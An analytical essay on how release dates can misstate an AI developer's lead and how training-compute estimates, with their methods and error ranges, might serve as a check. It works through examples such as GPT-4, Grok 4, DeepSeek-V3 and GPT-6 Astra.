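# Training compute as a check on who leads in AI

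## How release dates can misstate a lead, and what compute might add

A lead in AI is the time by which one developer reaches a given capability before another. If one company's model could first pass a certain test in March and a rival's in July, the first company led by four months on that test. Outsiders rarely know when a company first had such a model, so they usually go by the date it released one to the public. Computing power offers another kind of evidence. Training a large AI model takes a great deal of it, on specialised chips that somebody has to buy, house and supply with electricity, and some of this activity is visible from outside whether or not a model is ever released.

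A release-based measure compares the dates when developers first released a model that reached a given score. This requires a score that puts many models on one scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI computes from the results of many benchmark tests. In the table attached to Epoch AI's analysis of models up to May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a score of 150 and a release date of August 7, 2025. Google DeepMind's first model to pass that score was Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, so by this measure OpenAI led Google by a little over three months at a score of 150.

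OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, depends on the exact threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on November 24, 2025, with a score of 149.89, just short of 150, and Anthropic passed 150 only with Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. The lead is therefore six months at a threshold of 150 and about three and a half months at 149.8, although the index is uncertain by several points either way, far more than the difference between these thresholds.

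Epoch AI's method makes the measured lead less sensitive to small differences in score. Its analysis compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download, over the first five months of 2026. For each day, the analysts took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date when the world's best model was no better. They recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as matching an older leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average gap was four months. It would have been six months if they had required the open model to have a higher score.

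The measured lead also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison over 17 benchmarks, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private data but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The gap on an index of hacking skills was 6 to 7 months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Better benchmarks can narrow this range of estimates, but release dates would still depend on when a company chooses to publish.

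### The release lag

The release lag is the time between a model finishing training and its public release. Let F be the date on which a developer finishes a model and L the lag that follows, so that the release falls at F + L. For two developers, A and B, with models of equal capability, the lead of A that an outsider reads off the release dates is

measured lead = (F_B + L_B) − (F_A + L_A) = (F_B − F_A) + (L_B − L_A)

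The term F_B − F_A is A's true lead. The rest is error: B's lag minus A's lag.

Suppose A finishes its model in January and releases it in September, while B finishes in June and releases in August. A has the capability five months before B, but A takes eight months to release its model and B takes two. The lead measured by release dates is therefore 5 + (2 − 8) = −1 months, so B appears to be a month ahead.

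The error in a lead measured from release dates is the difference between the two companies' lags. If both wait half a year, the error is zero. Since a lag cannot be negative, the error is never larger than the longer lag. If no company ever held a model for more than two months, a company with a measured lead of four months would be ahead, though perhaps not by four months.

Companies have held models for much longer than that. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and released it seven months later, on March 14, 2023. Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, that OpenAI kept o1, the model that introduced long step-by-step reasoning, secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when the project already existed under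 the name Q*, to o1's release in September 2024. Both delays are longer than the three to six months by which OpenAI led its rivals in the ECI example above.

Buck and Anders also argue that competition now pushes companies to deploy models soon after training and testing, which is the best reason to think the problem has shrunk. Buck's median guess is that working inside a frontier company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This guess covers everything an employee learns that bears on safety, so it is only a loose guide to the release lag for any one model.

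Events in 2026 fit the argument less well. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for internal use on February 24, according to its system card. When the company published the card on April 7, it gave the model only to a small number of partners for defensive security work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A measure based on general release would miss this model, although outsiders could see its test results in the card. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI had told the US government it would delay its Astra model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI judged that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattack skills and needed stronger safeguards before release. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, at first to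 a limited set of organizations.

The lag between training and release can be hard to date at either end. OpenAI kept testing and improving GPT-4 after it finished training in August 2022, so the public received a slightly different model. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, the first for general use and the second for trusted partners only, so an analyst has to decide which counts as the release. Even an ordinary launch can have two dates. Epoch AI's table gives December 20, 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and April 16, 2025 as the release date of the version it tested. Switching from one to the other changes OpenAI's date by almost four months.

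Release dates may also be biased toward understating a lead. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that a model able to do the work of engineers and researchers is worth keeping in-house, because selling it gives competitors the same tool. Buck and Anders expect a company that is confident of its lead to feel less pressure to release. If they are right, the leading company will tend to wait longest between training a model and releasing it, and release dates will understate a lead most when it is large. This argument is based on incentives, and testing it would require the training dates of many models, which companies seldom publish.

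### From chips to a release

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model, normally counting only the final training run and not the experiments before it. According to the guide to its database of AI models, Epoch AI counts both pre-training, the long pass over general data, and the fine-tuning that follows. It estimates that training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. In a summary from mid-2026, Epoch AI called Grok 4's training run the largest known.

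AI chips differ widely in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 Google-designed TPU chips. Epoch AI puts their computing power at 2 million H100e, or about two and a half H100s per chip.

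Between the sale of a chip and the release of a model lies a chain of events:

1. A chip company sells chips.
2. The buyer installs them in a data center.
3. A developer uses some of them for a training run.
4. The run ends, and the developer has a finished model.
5. The developer releases the model, or keeps it.

Release dates capture the last step in developing an AI model, while estimates of chip sales capture the first, well before any decision about a release. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Sales figures show how much capacity is added, but not which developer will use it or for what.

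Studies of data centers observe the second link and can often tie the capacity to a company. The largest known site in late 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, where SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had about 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, China, had about 7% as much, which works out to roughly 100,000 H100e. Construction also reveals future capacity early, because a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. Epoch AI already expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028.

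An estimate of training compute describes the training run, the third link, but the information often doesn't come out until the fifth. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it disclosed that it had trained the model on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Epoch AI's database has a field for the date a model was published, announced or released, but none for the day training ended. The fourth link, the finished model, defines a lead, but outsiders rarely learn when a model was finished unless the company volunteers the date, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

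Chips in a warehouse or data center can be counted before a developer releases a model, but they are only indirect evidence of capability. Their owner may use them to answer customers' queries instead of training models. Even in training, they run well below their peak speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide gives 30 to 50% of peak as typical for large runs.

### Turning a compute ratio into months

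A lead is a time and compute is a quantity, so a comparison of compute needs a conversion. Suppose that the compute of leading training runs grows by a factor g every year, and that developer A's largest run used R times as much as developer B's. If B's runs grow at the same pace, then after t years they will have grown by g^t. B draws level with A's present run when g^t = R, which gives

years = ln R / ln g

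where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI's dashboard puts g at about 5 for language models since 2020, which means a doubling every 5.2 months. A tenfold gap then corresponds to ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

The result is not very sensitive to g within the range that Epoch AI thinks plausible, a 90% interval from 4 to 6. Rounded to whole months, the rule gives:

| Compute ratio | Growth of 4× a year | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 6× a year |
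|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 3× | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 10× | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| 30× | 29 | 25 | 23 |

Epoch AI's earlier *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated growth at 4.2-fold a year after 2018, which would lengthen the lead implied by the tenfold gap to 19 months. The uncertainty in R matters more, since Epoch AI considers even its "Confident" estimates accurate only to within a factor of three, which is equivalent to eight months of growth.

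GPT-4 and Grok 4 allow a rough check. Their estimated compute differs by a factor of about 24. Under the rule, that corresponds to a gap of just under two years, and they were released 28 months apart. The two gaps agree reasonably well, but Epoch AI classes the Grok 4 estimate as speculative, which by its definition means the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 30.

The growth rate g has to be the one for the quantity being compared. For chips sold per quarter, g is 2.5, so a tenfold gap amounts to 30 months. The rule also assumes that both developers grow at the same pace. If they do, the time since A was at B's present level equals the time B needs to reach A's present level. If B grows faster than A did, it will reach that level sooner than the ratio suggests, and if B cannot get chips, it may never reach it. The pace does vary between companies. Epoch AI reported in November 2026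 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

This arithmetic measures a gap in compute. It can measure a lead, and correct what release dates get wrong, only if the compute figure has a date that does not depend on the release and the amount of compute tracks capability. The second condition may not always hold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took between seven and eight times the training compute of GPT-5, which came out a month later, so the rule would put xAI about 15 months ahead. But GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI and Grok 4 scored 147. Both compute figures are speculative, so bad estimates may explain part of the conflict. The rest would mean that OpenAI got more capability out of each FLOP.

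## How the compute of a training run is estimated

Few AI companies publish the compute of their training runs, so outsiders have to estimate it for models such as GPT-4 and Grok 4. Epoch AI does this in three ways. Its analysts can calculate the number of arithmetic operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. They can multiply the number of chips by how long they ran. If the company hasn't disclosed the inputs for either method, they can infer the compute from the model's benchmark scores.

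### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two FLOP per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The total comes to six FLOP per parameter per token:

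training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the tokens count each time. Epoch AI prefers this method when enough information is public, because it needs no assumption about how much of the chips' capacity the training run used.

The factor of six is an approximation. For the original Transformer of 2017, whose design most language models still follow, Epoch AI's guide adds up the operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Multiplying six by the model's 210 million parameters and the 7.5 billion tokens it processed gives 9.5 × 10^18, about a third too much. Most of the excess comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, which hold almost 30% of the parameters. The model only looks values up in them and does no arithmetic. At fivefold growth a year, the error equals a little over two months of growth. It is smaller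 in large models, where the tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters.

Differences in counting conventions can cause larger errors. Some sources count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch AI counts it as two. An analyst who overlooks the difference will be off by a factor of two, or about five months of growth in training compute.

The most serious trap is the "mixture of experts", a design that divides a model into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Only the active parameters do any work. DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the count is

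6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would overstate the compute 18-fold, giving 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Converted to time, the error is almost 22 months.

This method requires a model's parameter count and the amount of data it was trained on, which the leading US companies tend to keep private. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It could use the method for only seven of them, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. None of the seven came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

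### Multiplying chips by time

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's worked example is OpenAI's image model iGPT-L, which OpenAI reported took about 2,500 days on a V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP a second. Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 30%, which gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

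Developers rarely report utilization, which is typically 30 to 50%. Assuming 50% instead of 30% raises an estimate by two thirds, which equals nearly four months of growth in training compute.

Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's recent chips do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI counts both kinds of operation equally. Its guide cites MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers used one V100 for a week but did not report the number format. Depending on the format, the estimate could change by a factor of four, which is about ten months of growth in training compute.

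Sometimes a company reveals only what the training cost. Dividing that cost by the hourly rental price of a chip gives the chip-hours, and the calculation continues as before. Epoch AI used this approach for Mistral Large, a French model. The estimate is only as precise as the cost figure. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and the analysts derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP from that. The gap between the two ends of the range equals about 16 months of growth in training compute.

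### Comparing the two methods on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test because its developer reported both the tokens and the chip-hours. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours:

- 2.664 million for pre-training
- 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts
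- 5,000 for post-training

The total excludes earlier research and experiments.

The H800 has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 2.788 million GPU-hours would produce 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The count from parameters and tokens was 3.3 × 10^24, so the implied utilization is 33%. The 14.8 trillion tokens all belong to pre-training, so a stricter comparison would leave out the hours after it, which raises the figure to 35%.

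Both results fall inside Epoch AI's typical range. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 30 to 50% utilization would have estimated between 3.0 and 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The count falls near the lower end of that range.

This agreement depends on the choice of number format. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process at twice the peak speed of 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek's utilization was about 17% relative to the 8-bit peak. An analyst who combined that peak with the usual 30 to 50% utilization would have overestimated the compute by a factor of two to three, equivalent to up to eight months of growth in training compute.

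DeepSeek supplied both sets of numbers, so their agreement supports the method but cannot rule out an error or omission in the company's reporting. The run was also small by 2026 standards, at 54 days on 2,048 chips, and keeping 100,000 chips equally busy is harder.

### An estimate for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has disclosed much less about GPT-6 Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman declined to discuss the model's architecture but said it was "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", meaning Nvidia's graphics processors for AI. Axios reported that OpenAI also called it the company's largest training run at the launch.

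Some coverage confused GPUs with racks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that OpenAI had used "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", a system that joins 72 GPUs in one rack. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) had the right unit in its headline, but the article added the words "server racks" after Huang's phrase. A hundred thousand racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs. At the 140 kilowatts per rack given by Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), they would draw 14 gigawatts before cooling. Brockman's statement makes clear that the figure refers to GPUs, and 100,000 of them would fill about 1,400 racks.

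The peak speed depends on the type of chip. If OpenAI used the GB200, the original Grace Blackwell system, each GPU could do about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers, two and a half times what an H100 can do. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of them would match GPT-4's estimated training compute every two and a half days.

The length of the run is not public. The table shows the training compute in FLOP for three possible lengths:

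| Length of run | 30% utilization | 40% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 3.9 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 | 6.5 × 10^26 |
| 90 days | 5.8 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 9.7 × 10^26 |
| 120 days | 7.8 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

The largest figure is 3.3 times the smallest, a difference of nine months if compute grows fivefold a year. Infobae says that the run lasted 90 to 120 days but gives no source. It also puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, but that figure is 100,000 GPUs multiplied by the same 90 to 120 days and an hourly price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU, so it is not independent evidence of the run's length.

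Other guesses for the length of the run are longer. *GPT 6*, a page on the website LifeArchitect, dates pre-training from about January to July 2026, again without a source. Six months at 40% utilization would mean 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes that training runs can last two to nine months, and nine months would give 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The number of chips is uncertain too. The table's estimate could be too low because "more than 100,000" is a minimum, or too high because OpenAI may not have used every chip for the whole run. Brockman also told Stratechery that much of the compute went into safety and alignment, so the total may overstate the compute used to make the model more capable.

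These figures make Astra's run about as large as Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or up to a few times larger. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold per year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Even a nine-month run at 50% utilization would fall just short of that. The shortfall may mean that Grok 4 was unusually large for its time, that OpenAI used far more than 100,000 chips, or that growth has slowed. If growth has slowed, a given ratio of compute represents more months than the fivefold rule implies.

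### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a company discloses nothing useful about a model's data or hardware, Epoch AI can still estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores, because larger training runs tend to produce higher scores. The analysts collect the results of models whose compute is known, such as Meta's Llama 3, and fit an S-shaped curve relating compute to score for each available benchmark. They use each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the score of the model whose compute is unknown, then take the median of these estimates.

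In mid-2025 Epoch AI used this method to estimate the training compute of several leading models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25 FLOP) and GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP). To test the method, the analysts removed models with known compute from the data one at a time and estimated the compute of each from the remaining models. The average error was a factor of 2.2, or about six months of growth, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0, the upper end of which equals a full year of growth. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3, was 4.6 times its true compute, while the estimate for Llama 3 405B was about a third too low.

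The analysts did not apply the method to reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer. That extra compute may raise a model's score, so the curves could overestimate its training compute. Epoch AI therefore gave no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and said only that training each had probably taken more than 10^25 FLOP. This restriction matters more now that the leading models all reason this way.

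Even where the method works, it cannot provide an independent check on a lead measured by benchmarks. Let C be a model's true training compute. Let e be its algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability its developer gets from each FLOP, compared with the models that define the curve. A model with e = 2 scores as well as a reference model with twice its compute. The method has no way to tell the two apart, so in the absence of other errors it gives

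estimated compute = e × C

Suppose developers A and B both use 10^25 FLOP, but A is twice as efficient. The method will estimate 2 × 10^25 FLOP for A and 10^25 for B, which converts to a five-month lead in compute for A, even though they used the same amount. A's higher estimate is just its higher benchmark scores expressed in FLOP. The formula overestimates compute for unusually efficient models, which is consistent with DeepSeek-V2's inflated estimate, although noise in the benchmarks could also explain some of the inflation.

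Epoch AI therefore tells users to exclude these estimates from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute, and its database records the estimation method so they can. Filtering by method may miss some cases, because benchmark results can enter an estimate indirectly. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Epoch AI combined benchmark results with hardware details. For Claude Opus 4, the analysts reasoned upward from the probable size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the figure for that model came from its benchmark scores.

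### The size of the errors in months

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels, which correspond to 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. An estimate can be "Confident" even if the analysts had to assume the utilization. If the number format is also unreported, as with MedBERT, the label may drop to "Likely". Epoch AI's example of a "Speculative" estimate is the one for GPT-4, which rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of training.

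The table converts these factors into months at fivefold growth a year. A lead depends on two models, so the last column gives the error in the ratio of their compute. It assumes that both estimates have the same label and that their errors are unrelated, which makes the error in months √2 times that for one model.

| Label | Error factor | Error for one model | Error for a comparison of two |
|---|---|---|---|
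| Confident | 3× | 8 months | 12 months |
| Likely | 10× | 17 months | 24 months |
| Speculative | 31× | 26 months | 36 months |

Release dates put OpenAI three to six months ahead of its rivals, a lead smaller than the error in a single "Confident" estimate of training compute. When two such estimates are compared, one developer's compute has to be almost five times the other's before the interval excludes equal compute.

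The errors in two estimates can be related. If two developers use the same type of chip at the same unknown utilization, an analyst who assumes the wrong utilization will misjudge both runs by the same proportion, and the ratio between them will still be right. Comparisons between similar runs can therefore be more accurate than the table suggests. Comparisons can be less accurate than it suggests if the analyst has to use a different method for each developer.

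The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are both labeled "Speculative", the weakest rating, and Grok 4's is seven to eight times higher. If that label describes their uncertainty accurately and the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, there is only about a 75% chance that Grok 4 used more compute. Other evidence, such as the number of chips xAI had, might justify more confidence, but the two estimates alone do not.

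### Which models of 2026 have an estimate

Compute estimates have become scarcer just as leads have become harder to judge from release dates. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, eight already had no compute figure, including o1, o3 and GPT-4.1. Epoch AI says it generally adds major models to its database within two weeks of release, but entries do not have to include a compute estimate.

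In late September 2026, almost three weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, a summary by Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Between early November and early December, Epoch AI published research on chips, data centers and company spending, but no training-compute estimate for any model released in 2026. One of those studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 and Astra, which then had the two highest ECI scores, but no public estimate of training compute appears to exist for either.

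xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027. The projection covers only announced models whose compute outsiders can estimate, so developers may well have trained others.

For the leading models of 2026, the closest thing to a disclosure is Brockman's remark about 100,000 GPUs, which refers to the original GPT-6 Astra. Every figure in the table above also depends on a guess about how long those GPUs ran.

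## Whether training-run data escape the release lag

Measuring a lead in training compute requires a date for each model, usually the day it became public. Epoch AI gives a publication date for 3,718 of the 3,731 models in its database. If an analyst uses these dates to measure the time between two developers first reaching, for example, 10^26 FLOP, the result includes the difference between their release lags, because each model was published some time after its training ended. A lead in benchmark scores includes the same difference.

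In the earlier example, developer A finishes its model five months before B but holds it six months longer. If both used 10^26 FLOP, the compute plot shows B a month ahead.

Converting a compute ratio into months doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose that both developers' largest runs grow by a factor of g every year, and that A and B publish their models L_A and L_B years after finishing them. On any given day, the largest run that outsiders know about is one that the developer finished a full lag earlier, when its runs were smaller. If the true ratio of A's compute to B's is R, outsiders will see

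observed ratio = R × g^(L_B − L_A)

and the conversion rule then gives

years = ln R / ln g + (L_B − L_A)

If the release lag is eight months for A and two months for B, and training compute grows fivefold a year, A's compute relative to B's will look smaller than it is by a factor of 2.2. This understates A's lead by six months, the same error as before.

Epoch AI also uses publication dates in its research on trends. It defines a "frontier" model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when released. If a developer holds a model for seven months, the model is ranked against runs that have had seven more months to grow, in which time training compute increases by a factor of about 2.6. Epoch AI measures how long a chip stays useful for frontier training from the chip's launch to the publication date of the last known frontier model trained on it, so the measured lifespan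 includes that model's release lag.

A shrinking release lag inflates the measured growth of compute, while a constant lag has no effect because it moves every model by the same amount. If the lag fell from seven months to one over 36 months of training, that progress would appear in 30 months of releases, and fivefold annual growth would look almost sevenfold. The conversion rule would then give too few months for every compute ratio.

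Imprecise dates usually matter less. When Epoch AI knows only the month of publication, it enters the 15th, and when it knows only the year, it enters July 1, which may be off by half a year. The best-known models have exact launch dates, though these can vary by country. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis of 375 releases by four US companies, notes that companies have sometimes released models late in those markets or not at all.

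### Runs missing from the database

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* guide requires reliable documentation of a model's existence. The analysts find new models by following the news, companies' releases and benchmark results, and by running a weekly automated search for newly released models. The database has an "Unreleased" category for models that the public cannot use. It could include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic documented but did not put on general sale, though not a run that its developer never mentions.

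Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI companies sometimes use their extra chips to train larger models that are not yet ready or that need more than one attempt. These models may be released later, but by then the company may have trained something larger.

A company might also keep its largest model private. One participant in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) predicted that companies would train a large model and use it only to teach cheaper ones, a technique called distillation, because selling the large model would be uneconomical and would let competitors distill it too. The database might then contain only the cheaper model. If the private one took ten times as much compute, the developer would appear about 17 months behind its true position,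 assuming compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI tries to record the version of each model that used the most compute, but it can only choose among the versions it knows about.

Half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and 20% expected public release. If this small group is right, the database may miss more of the largest runs in future.

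Disclosure rules might fill some of the gaps. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that users, researchers and journalists produce information about a model once a company releases it, while internal use produces none. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but companies submit them to the state confidentially.

There is no standard procedure for reporting on internal models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The paper acknowledges developers' legitimate worry that details about computing could alert competitors to a new pre-training run long before its release. It suggests telling auditors and regulators first how internal models relate to public ones, and telling the public after a short delay. The public would still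 receive this information late, even from a cooperative company.

### Dating a model by the end of its training

The natural way to avoid the release lag is to use the date training ended instead of the publication date. Epoch AI's database doesn't help much with this, because it gives the length of training for only 15% of its models, and the length gives the end date only if the start date is known. Analysts therefore have to look for evidence one model at a time, and different kinds of evidence give dates for different points in a model's development.

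A statement from the developer is the best evidence, but it can be ambiguous. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. Buck and Anders take this to mean the end of pre-training, and OpenAI's launch announcement supports that reading. In it, OpenAI said it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, using lessons from adversarial testing and from ChatGPT (quoted in Willison 2023). ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so some of this work must have come after that. If the work included post-training, OpenAI was still making the model less than four months before its release.

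The end of pre-training is still a good date to use for GPT-4 when judging who leads in compute. According to Amodei, until 2023 companies mainly scaled up pre-training and added only a little training afterward. The date is worse for later models, because Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, from small sums to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. The more compute a developer uses after pre-training, the more that date understates how long the model took to reach its total compute.

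Second-hand reports can be misleading about which milestone a model has reached, as well as the date. Enterprise DNA (2026), a vendor's blog that credits the news site The Information, reported that an OpenAI model codenamed "Spud" had completed pre-training on March 24, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) later identified Spud as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on April 23. If the earlier report was right, OpenAI had just 30 days for post-training, testing and launch.

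The 30-day figure is doubtful because SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, was already assessing pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 on April 2. That date comes from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post that collects public information about outside testers' access. If pre-training ended on March 24, OpenAI would have had nine days to turn the raw model into a testable one. It may have finished pre-training earlier, or the phase that ended on March 24 may have been something other than pre-training.

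Companies sometimes say when their staff began using a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives February 24 as the date staff received the first early version. Anthropic saved several snapshots of the model during training and ran most of the card's evaluations on the final one, so it probably kept training the model after February 24. It must have finished by April 7, when it published the card. Treating February 24 as the end of training could therefore be wrong by up to six weeks.

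Access for outside testers has the same weakness, because it shows that a working version existed on a certain day but not that the developer had finished it. OpenAI gave testers snapshots of GPT-4o "at different stages of training" from early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch, so the release lag was probably shorter than that.

A model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest information in its training data, gives the earliest date that training could have ended. Training may end much later. Developers usually gather most of the data before pre-training starts, and Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If a cutoff marks the start of a run, the gap between the cutoff and the end of training has been growing too. Developers can also add newer text in post-training, so the cutoff is a poor guide even to when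 a run started.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3

Amodei's essay is a rare comparison of two rivals by training date. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 six months later, in December. Writing at the end of January 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier and that DeepSeek had trained its model in November or December. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of US models that were 7 to 10 months older. That range matches the gap between the two training dates, since DeepSeek had trained its model about two months before he wrote.

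If the training dates Amodei gave are right, Anthropic released Sonnet two to five months after training it, while DeepSeek released V3 within about a month or two. Anthropic's release lag would then have been one to four months longer than DeepSeek's.

However, Amodei may have meant "9-12 months ago" as a rough date for the end of training or as the period during which training took place. In the second case, Anthropic finished in late April 2024, about seven months before the other run ended. The upper figure of ten months would then compare the start of Anthropic's run with the end of the other, and correcting for the release lag would add only about a month to the lead.

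Sonnet's knowledge cutoff also favors the lower end of the range. Simon Willison noticed that the model gives April 2024 as its cutoff when asked. This surprised him because he expected the cutoff to fall at the start of training, and Amodei's dates put that start as early as January. If the model's answer is correct, Anthropic cannot have finished training before April. Models can be wrong about their own cutoffs, so this only weakly supports a figure near seven months.

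Amodei also has a stake in the comparison. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend US export controls on AI chips, which is easier to do if DeepSeek is well behind. Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a community article published a day or so later, adds that Anthropic had no reasoning model at the time and so had an interest in playing down DeepSeek's. However, Amodei is one of the few people who know when Anthropic trained Sonnet, though he is an outsider when it comes to DeepSeek's dates.

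The same article objects that Amodei mixed up two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original and an improved one that Anthropic released under the same name in October 2024. According to the article, the October version beat DeepSeek-V3 at coding, but the "7-10 months older" model was the original. The October version came out only two months before V3. Amodei did not specify which version his training dates referred to. If he meant the newer one, Anthropic held it for six to nine months before releasing it.

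The objection weakens Amodei's claim that Sonnet was still ahead more than it weakens the estimate of 7 to 10 months, which depends only on the original model's training date and its rough equality with V3. Amodei thought V3 was behind the US models by a factor of about two in training cost. Because a lead has to be measured between models of equal capability, that gap adds about five months if compute grows fivefold a year, though improvements in algorithms would reduce that. By his own account, then, the true lead was longer than the gap between the training dates.

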